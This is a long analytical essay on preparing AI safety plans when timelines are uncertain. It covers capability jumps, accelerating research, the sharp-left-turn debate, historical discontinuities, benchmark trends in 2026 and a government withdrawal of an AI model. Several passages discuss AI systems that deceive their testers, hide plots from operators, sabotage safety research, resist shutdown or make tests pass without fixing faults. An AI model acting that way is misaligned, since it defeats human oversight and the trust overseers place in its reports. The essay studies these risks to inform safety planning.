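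How quickly foresight fades also depends on the subject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six models on ten economic variables and found that some were reasonably well calibrated even 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. But those ranges can be very wide. One of the successful models was the random walk, which in its simplest form predicts that a variable will stay where it is now. Its margin of error grows with the square root of time, so the margin at 25 years is five times the margin at one year. Economists can estimate such margins from long runs of data, which planners don't have for AI companies or AI laws.

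How far off a danger is can affect the danger itself as well as people's view of it. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of climate change. If it had very large effects within the next decade, the cause would probably be some unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions. Work well suited to the early danger might do little about the later one.

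Ord's own conclusion was mostly about when to do each kind of work. If direct work on a distant problem is likely to be misdirected, people can spend the early years bringing others into the field and improving its direction, and leave more of the direct work until later. For the charity, nearsightedness is a good reason not to fund detailed plans for AI in twenty years' time, but not a reason to drop the students, who can choose their problems once they see them more clearly.

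### No time to plan later

Planning has to happen now if transformative AI is two years away, but if it is twenty years away, people can do much of the planning later, with better information. If it arrives early, the world would still be familiar, so a plan made for the near scenario would fit. Because time may be short, Shah and colleagues aim for "anytime" safeguards, which a company should be able to add quickly to its existing training methods whenever it needs them.

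The charity's original figures give a 30% chance of AI in two years. If each project does good in proportion to its years of useful work, starting the researchers a year late would lose half their value in the two-year future and a twentieth in the twenty-year future, or about 1.0 point on average. Starting the students a year late would lose one of their 16 useful years in the twenty-year future, or about 0.4 points. By this argument, if the charity can start only one project this year, it should start with the researchers, even though the students are the better project.

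That result holds for a single year's delay. Directors who think each January that AI is still two years away could keep postponing the students indefinitely. After ten years, the students would have lost ten of their 16 useful years. Ord wrote for Forethought that he had hesitated to start *The Precipice* because transformative AI might have been too close. The book later led many people to work on existential risks. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both projects needed a long lead time, and a strict policy of preparing for the near scenario first would have delayed or prevented them.

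Following this argument is riskier when everyone does it. If ten funders all prepare only for a near scenario that has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 70% chance that none of them is ready for what happens. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society will be least ready. According to the published summary, the mistake is to treat one timeline as certain while "letting everyone else make the same bet". A European AI project makes no sense if transformative AI is two years away, but Ord thinks it could be the most important thing to build if transformative AI is ten years away.

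Some good ideas also take longer than two years to find. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord thinks this idea took long thought and a change in what governments were willing to consider, since it meant destroying weapons they had already built. A planner who assumed that politics would stay the same could easily have dismissed it.

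Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society still do too little about early AI, while specialists in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on it. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for early AI for fear of looking foolish. If it has a 1% chance of arriving, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted them. A government that has done nothing about early AI can therefore start preparing without worrying that too many others are doing the same, but a new research group should first check what similar groups are doing.

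### A first exercise or a final choice

The scenario most like the present would be just as concrete and practical to prepare for if it had a 1% chance of happening. These qualities therefore support using it as a first exercise, but they don't justify committing a budget to it.

Nearsightedness and readiness are reasons about what effort achieves, so they can justify spending money on the near scenario as well as thinking about it, but only in proportion to how likely that scenario is. Readiness is much the stronger reason, and it best supports plans and safeguards that would take too long to prepare once AI was close. Neither reason is enough for a government to settle on the near scenario permanently, because a government is responsible for whatever future arrives. A small group with the right skills can reasonably specialise in it permanently, provided that others prepare for later AI.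 The charity, which puts the chance of AI in two years at 30%, has good reason to pay the researchers first, but not to keep putting off the students.

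## How a break with the present defeats the plan

Suppose the charity pays its experienced researchers and they write a good plan for a world like today's. Four kinds of change could still defeat it. AI could suddenly become far more capable than the effort going into it would suggest. Progress could speed up until people can't respond in time, even though each step follows smoothly from the one before. Developers could switch to a different way of building AI. Political or legal changes could alter who builds AI and what they may do with it. Each kind of change would undermine a different part of the plan and have different warning signs.

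### A jump in ability

Whether something counts as a jump depends on what we measure progress against. Shah and colleagues measure it against inputs, meaning computing power, data and research effort. Suppose Magma doubles the computing power behind each new model, and each doubling so far has raised the share of security holes its models can exploit by five percentage points. A rise from 15% to 20% with the next model would be smooth progress, but a rise from 15% to 90% would be a jump, however long the training took. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If Magma had been doubling its computing power once a year, the jump to 90% would equal 15 years of earlier progress.

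The plan fails because its forecast is wrong. Magma tests its current model, estimates what the next one will be able to do, and prepares safeguards for that. After a jump, the next model can break into most systems, but Magma's safeguards were designed for a model without that ability. Magma can spot a jump by looking for a large gap between its predicted and measured scores, so it needs to write down its predictions before training. Even then, it will miss an ability that nobody thought to test. Shah and colleagues also worry that someone outside a company could find a new way to get more out of a model already on sale, which would give its users abilities that were never tested for safety.

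According to Shah and colleagues, a plan that relies on forecasts can survive surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes in one jump from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Reliability matters because the gravest harms depend on complicated plans. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish a 20-step plan about 1% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. A jump to 80% therefore leaves some time to react. It leaves less if attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures, because the less reliable model would have about a 69% chance of finishing the plan at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

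Each surprise may need an emergency effort, so surprises are too frequent when a company can't deal with them all using reasonable resources. They are too general when many abilities improve together. If a model suddenly becomes excellent at finding security holes but still can't run a long operation, an attacker needs skilled people to do the rest, which limits the harm. A general jump would remove the need for those people. Without the three conditions, Magma would have to guard against any ability appearing at any time, and Shah and colleagues accept that this would take too many resources to be feasible.

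### Smooth progress, but less time

Shah and colleagues set no limit on how much AI can improve in a month. If AI systems gave Magma the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, ten years of research could take about five weeks, assuming the work divided up perfectly. Progress would seem to jump over those weeks, but it could be entirely smooth relative to research effort, which would have jumped too.

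Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Shah and colleagues describe a simple model from the economics of research, in which AI does all the work of improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips:

*dA/dt = θc^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1*

*A* is the efficiency of the software, and *dA/dt* is how fast it is improving. *c* is the stock of computing power, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out. The exponent γ combines three effects of better software: it does more research on the same chips (λ), the remaining problems are harder (−β), and the same percentage improvement adds more when the software is already good (+1).

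If the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and β is 1, so that each later doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the previous one.

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 1.2 | Months if *r* = 0.83 |
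|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 6th | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 17.3 |
| All ten together | 35 | 108 |

If *r* is 1.2 and Magma needs three months to find a problem, fix it and check the fix, it can just keep up until the end of the sixth doubling. After that, the software doubles in efficiency again before each fix is ready. The first six doublings take about 26 months and the last four take less than nine, so a company could spend two years confirming that its procedures work and then find within a few months that they no longer do. If *r* is 0.83, the same procedures get easier to follow every year.

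Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Their best data, from computer chess, gave an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts 1 only slightly more than one standard error away. For four other kinds, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too limited to rule out a lower value.

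The model also omits AI researchers' need for computing power to run experiments as well as to think. A shortage would slow them down, though companies would probably keep buying chips, which would speed things up. The equation applies only once AI does all the research, and it tracks efficiency, so we can't tell from it when any particular dangerous ability will appear. With *r* at 1.2, it predicts infinite efficiency after about 46 months, so some factor it omits must slow the growth before then. The model is useful for showing how a constant response time can become too slow, but not for predicting dates.

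In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of economic tasks to AI that could do all of them. Even with no sudden jumps, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five.

Acceleration defeats the parts of a plan that take a fixed amount of human time, such as audits, hiring and legislation. Magma can watch for acceleration by comparing the time needed to fix a problem with the time needed to build the next model. Acceleration can also break the condition about frequency, even if surprises stay equally frequent relative to inputs. If every doubling of inputs brings one nasty surprise, the staff have six months to deal with the first but less than two months to deal with the tenth.

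Shah and colleagues' remedy is to have AI speed up safety work as well. They expect the two kinds of research to accelerate at similar rates at first, because both involve running experiments and building datasets, but don't claim to know whether this will last. An AI system with goals of its own could also sabotage the safety research it was doing. The remedy also helps only with work that AI can do, so a legislature that takes two years to pass a law won't cut that to two months just because its advisers work faster.

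### New methods and new rules

Magma's plan depends on people scoring an AI system's work during training. If today's methods stopped producing progress and nothing replaced them, much of the plan would become irrelevant, but so would much of the danger. Shah and colleagues say their own approach would fail "relatively gracefully" in that case. If another method replaced today's, they would have to rethink the approach from the beginning.

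How much of the plan survived would depend on the details of the new method. A system that learned a great deal while people were using it might drift away from the goals it had when Magma tested it, and good test results would then no longer be reliable. Dangerous abilities might also come from combining several simple components that anyone could copy. Magma could add safeguards to its own component, but an attacker could rebuild it without them. Magma could recognize either case by noticing that the most capable systems no longer fit its tests, perhaps because there is no finished model to examine before release. Magma's right to halt a project would probably survive the change, as would whistleblower protections.

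A political break leaves the technical methods sound but removes the people who were going to use them. Suppose a government takes control of Magma's project on security grounds and forbids staff to share results with competitors. The tests still work, but Magma can no longer give its alignment research to the companies that need it, and the person who decides whether to release a system may never have read the plan. Emergency powers, secret contracts and officials overruling the company on a release would all be warning signs of such a break.

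Smooth technical progress makes a break with the present more likely. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Continuity Assumptions* that if AI abilities rise without a jump, the world will get strange before it gets extremely strange, and politics will probably be part of that.

A plan built around the near scenario needs both smooth AI progress and stable politics. Tests on this year's model are a good guide to next year's only if progress is smooth, but smooth progress gives politics time to change unless it is as fast as in Karnofsky's scenario. In that case, Magma's problem is how quickly it can respond.

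### The sharp left turn

Testing a safety method on weak AI systems is useful only if the results help predict how it will work on strong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they help enough. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he argues that developers can safely try out a method only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the method must eventually work on systems that could. Those systems have options that the weak ones lacked, so new problems may appear and old ones may return. For example, a strong system might gain a lot by deceiving its testers, while a weak one gains little because they will catch it. If the method fails the first time it is used on a system that could kill everyone, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", nobody survives to improve it.

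Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares calls the moment of failure the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI in video games and simulations. Its systems follow plain English instructions, let certain characters switch them off and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides alignment was easy. Then one system starts to reason well in situations far outside anything it met in training, and its good behaviour does not carry over to them.

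Soares attributes the difference to the fact that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work almost everywhere. He says nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its makers wanted, and a habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way of nearly any goal. His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for food and sex because these spread their genes. When humans became able to understand this, they invented condoms rather than starting to care about spreading their genes.

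Paul Christiano's earlier *Takeoff speeds* (2018) challenges the idea that this change would be sudden. It argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version, which will already transform the world. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year.

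In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a precursor but denied that it must have a similar effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. An AI that could hide 95% of a plot from its operators would wait rather than carry out 95% of it. Christiano's essay had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a fairly small change in design can hugely increase generality, whatever the designer was aiming at.

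In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought it could learn a lot beforehand by creating and studying small-scale versions of alignment failures, including deception. He also thought a safety method doesn't need to survive a single large jump from weak to strong systems, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He worried more about institutions, because companies can sell valuable AI without solving alignment and so may never feel forced to solve it.

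Kulveit argues that if developers keep testing a model for deception and its ability to deceive grows gradually, they should at some point have an in-between version that tries to deceive them and does it badly. They can then study it, show it to sceptics and slow down. But Kulveit also says that continuity does not imply safety, because developers might align every individual system almost perfectly and people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. One commenter objected that a smooth rise from a small child's level to superintelligence within 24 hours would help no one, and that people might well waste even two years. Kulveit thought developers with sensible oversight could still stop at around human level, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had made them careful. That is possible, but continuity then helps only if someone has already set up a way to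 stop.

Good test results on weak systems can't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect those too. Catching weak systems in clumsy deception would support Kulveit's claim that there is an intermediate stage to learn from, but it wouldn't show that the remedies keep working. Soares accepts that this makes his view inconvenient. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels, so planners can't watch for them. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision the AI has, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

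Christiano's replies give good reasons to keep testing, but they don't make it safe to rely on the results. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If a method passes a test on one model, Magma has a reason to take a small next step and test again, but it would be reckless to treat the result as proof that the method will work on a system a hundred times more capable.

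### Britain's plan for influenza

Preparing for one familiar scenario can leave a country unready for other dangers of the same kind, as Britain found with Covid-19. In 2019 many people, in Britain and abroad, thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic. Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

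The British government's 2019 risk assessment had two main scenarios for infectious disease. In one, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease infected about 2,000 people and killed 200 before basic contact tracing brought it under control. Officials based the second scenario entirely on the 2002–03 SARS outbreak. Covid was a new disease, as in the second scenario, but it spread on the scale of the first, and Britain had no plan for that combination.

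Influenza was a sensible place to start. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett says it is still the greatest pandemic risk. Officials also said their scenarios weren't predictions. But a 2010 review had warned that people might read them that way, and in practice the influenza scenario came to represent every pandemic. One slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, told the inquiry that the secretariat didn't realistically have the capacity to plan for several different pandemics.

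Some of the 2011 influenza strategy also applied to Covid. It aimed to limit the damage to health, society and the economy and to keep the public's trust. It took into account that the outcome would depend on the disease, the capacity of public services and how people behaved. Its advice to wash hands, limit close contact and stay at home made sense for both diseases.

The more specific parts of the strategy worked badly for Covid. The strategy assumed that nobody could contain a new influenza virus, so Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand to pandemic scale. The programme for rarer, more dangerous diseases routinely used these measures in small outbreaks, but its planners and the pandemic planners worked separately. The strategy also presumed that the government would rely on voluntary advice and encourage healthy people to carry on as normal,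 but on 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. The break was political as well as medical, and officials had never properly examined what such an order would do to the economy or to vulnerable people. Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when it first encountered Covid.

Choosing influenza explains only part of the failure. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid arrived, told the inquiry that planning to cope with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them was a bigger mistake than targeting influenza. He had been in charge of the strategy since 2018 and had an obvious interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited, but the figures partly support him. The strategy aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, so it might have looked just as bad in a severe influenza pandemic, the scenario it was designed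 for.

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that no country can keep a specific response ready for every possibility, but that some "generic capabilities" are useful in most of them. For Magma, these might include spare computing power for safety tests, staff who can examine an unfamiliar kind of model, and the authority to stop a training run at short notice. Finding out which capabilities are missing takes much less work than writing a full plan for every future. British officials could have kept their scenario of a small SARS-like outbreak and dropped only the assumption that a few contact tracers would be enough to stop it. They would then have seen that the country had no way of tracing contacts on a national scale.

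## How often progress has broken from its trend

How much Magma or the charity should spend guarding against these breaks depends partly on how often they happen. The record is long for older technologies, which may not resemble AI, and short for AI itself.

### Ten jumps in 38 trends

The long record comes mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. The group collected cases that sounded like sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each case, it looked for a measure with a historical record, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

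The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. A century of progress in five years was therefore a 95-year jump. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly departed from the past trend. The second test ruled out many apparent jumps in noisy or patchy records.

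Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events passed both tests. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Of the modern events, nuclear weapons made the largest jump, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

As in Goodman's problem with the graph, the size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve the researcher expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size soon after the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years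 early.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this share is at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It also includes any trend that ever jumped, and some of the records cover thousands of years, so it isn't the chance that AI will jump in the next year or even the next century. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% over a decade.

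That yearly rate may be too low for AI, because little progress happened in many of those years. The tallest buildings, for example, took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. A technology that makes as much progress in five years as another made in five centuries has had as many opportunities to jump. Grace also calculated that large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. For planners estimating whether a particular AI ability will arrive in a jump, 14% is a better starting point than 0.1%, though the choice of trends probably inflates it too.

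The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't, and that 12 of the 50 (24%) had seen a "big" one. Although the sample is fairer, these judgements are rougher because they came mostly from reading about each technology rather than measuring it. Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test for large, robust jumps, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

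Earlier studies by AI Impacts provide a small check on that guess. They covered seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found large, robust jumps in three. So about 10% over a technology's whole history looks more reasonable than 32%, although seven cases are very few. For AI, Sempere raised the figure to 30%, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps at all, and admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis.

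The historical cases are more useful for showing where jumps tend to happen. Features of particular products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for everything else. By analogy, Magma should expect more surprises in a narrow ability, such as finding one kind of security hole, than in its models' average performance.

Jumps also happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Early aircraft got steadily faster, but they did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could fly far enough. They then crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Someone could have anticipated this jump by following aircraft as well as ships, but not by following ships alone.

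A jump was often the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace noticed this pattern quickly and thought it needed checking.

Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But ten years is far too coarse a threshold for planning, because a model eight years ahead of its trend would invalidate every forecast Magma had made and still not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

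### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before 2025, AI researchers studied jumps mainly by asking whether they could predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. They could predict one measure, how well a model guesses the next word of a text. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the finished model's performance on this measure from trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

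Particular abilities were harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extending the small models' scores could not have predicted it.

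Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting credit rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, most of the sudden improvements became gradual. They also made ordinary image-recognition systems appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

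Partial credit can reveal an ability before it becomes useful, which helps a company that tests its models. It's less reassuring for a hospital under cyberattack, because a program that is 90% right is useless to the attacker until it works. The score that matters may therefore be the one that counts only working programs, and that score can jump suddenly. A company also has to know which ability to measure before it can look for gradual improvement.

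David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that a model's average score across tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In predictions from models trained with a tenth of the computing power, the typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard tasks and 18 points for a single task. The history of ships and aircraft also suggests that averages progress more smoothly than their parts.

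### A small jump and a much faster trend

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year.

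The jump at the changeover was small. On the day of that release, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for earlier models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster trend mattered more, since by September 2026 it had added 16 points beyond what two more years at the old rate would have added. Grace noticed the same pattern in older technologies, where faster progress followed the jump.

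Thirteen models set new records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. None was more than 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress, above the trend line. Epoch fitted the line to those same models, which makes a close fit somewhat more likely, but a later model also fits. Extended to September 2026, the line reaches 165 to 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was setting records that month, scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

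A straight line may still be the wrong description of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. But some curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models very intensively because a computer can check the answers.

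The other well-known measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia's summary, or about 15 doublings in seven years. The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had thought horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but they didn't, and progress that year involved no very large jumps.

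The best candidate for a jump came a few months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the 2025 rate, that improvement would have taken five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 appears to have arrived about three months ahead of the trend. However, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66, and the low end would be hardly any improvement on Opus 4.5.

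Time horizons are a poor way to detect jumps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated them for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 may therefore have improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. A jump would show up in the horizons of individual models, which we know much less precisely than the slope of the trend.

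### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

The most dramatic result of the period came on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

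This apparent leap could have come from steady progress. Scores on a fixed set of problems tend to move slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by a factor of about 1.6 every month, the score would have climbed from 20% to 80% in less than six months. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether that happened. But fast, steady progress is the more likely explanation, because the general index had no large jump over the same period, and Astra's score on the mathematics version of the index was 170, only four points above its overall score.

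For many plans, the distinction makes little difference. A government that assumed in July 2025 that AI couldn't do research-level mathematics had about a year to revise that assumption. The best models also went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Faster still inside one company

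The strongest evidence of a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

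It is hard to judge how much weight this deserves. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to tests than other companies'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check either possibility. METR's data also included unreleased models, so the public index could look steady for some months after progress inside a company had sped up.

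Even at face value, this is acceleration and not a jump.

Progress is also uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that AI's abilities were becoming more difficult to measure, and METR added harder and more open-ended tasks to its tests. One task was to design a new test of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The fast trend therefore doesn't yet cover everything a researcher does, but it still could, since FrontierMath would have looked equally far beyond AI's reach in July 2025.

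### How the forecasters did

Most forecasters expected slower progress than this, including the expert panel and the superforecasters mentioned earlier, and people who work on the subject every day. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast a little in case progress had sped up. By early March she thought the forecast was much too low. She had got the shape of the curve right but gave too much weight to its older, slower part.

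*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, at first erred in the other direction. A self-assessment early the next year found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about two thirds of the predicted pace. Progress has since moved ahead of the scenario on at least one measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's findings at Anthropic with the scenario and puts progress several months ahead. That comparison is at least as uncertain as METR's estimate.

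The scenario may have predicted the order of events better than their dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026, and "something like the fight over Fable", a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The post's author helped write *AI 2027*, and "something like" is a generous standard. Still, a planner who used the scenario to ask what a government might do to a leading AI company would have been better prepared for June 2026 than one who assumed politics would stay the same.

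### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It set a record on the Epoch index, scoring half a point above the trend line. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw it and the closely related Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

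Fable 5 returned with stricter filters. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* says an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answered requests that the filters flagged as risky, reportedly including some from programmers doing ordinary debugging. Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower than in June on one test of practical software work. AI ability had followed its trend almost exactly that month, while the ability customers could buy rose, disappeared, and came back lower.

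The Commerce Department used powers it already had, without a new law from any legislature, so a planner who counted AI laws to see whether politics had changed would have seen no change. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month on government access to new models disclaimed any licensing requirement. Events like this have no trend line or sensible yearly rate, because each one changes how companies and officials behave afterwards. After this one, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

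### What is left of the 2022 scenario

Karnofsky's Magma scenario describes what would follow if transformative AI arrived very soon after 2022. It hasn't arrived, which would count against a forecast but not against a conditional scenario. The scenario still shows which features of 2022 a careful observer thought worth holding fixed, and four years later we can check how well those features have lasted.

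| Feature | Magma scenario, 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Neural networks that learn by trial and error | The same |
| Source of feedback | People approve or disapprove of the AI's work | People, and programs that check answers automatically |
| Developers | A few leading companies, one of them perhaps well ahead | Mostly the same leaders, closely matched, with more rivals |
| Law | Much as in 2022 | New AI laws, and old powers used in new ways |
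| Seeing inside models | People understand little | Still little, but models write out some of their reasoning |

The basic method has changed least. The source of feedback has changed enough to affect Magma's plan, which deals mostly with AI that learns to please its human judges. A model marked by a program can instead learn to get good marks from the program, for example by making a test pass without fixing the fault. Some of Magma's remedies, such as looking for strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, apply to both problems, but better human judges help much less with the second.

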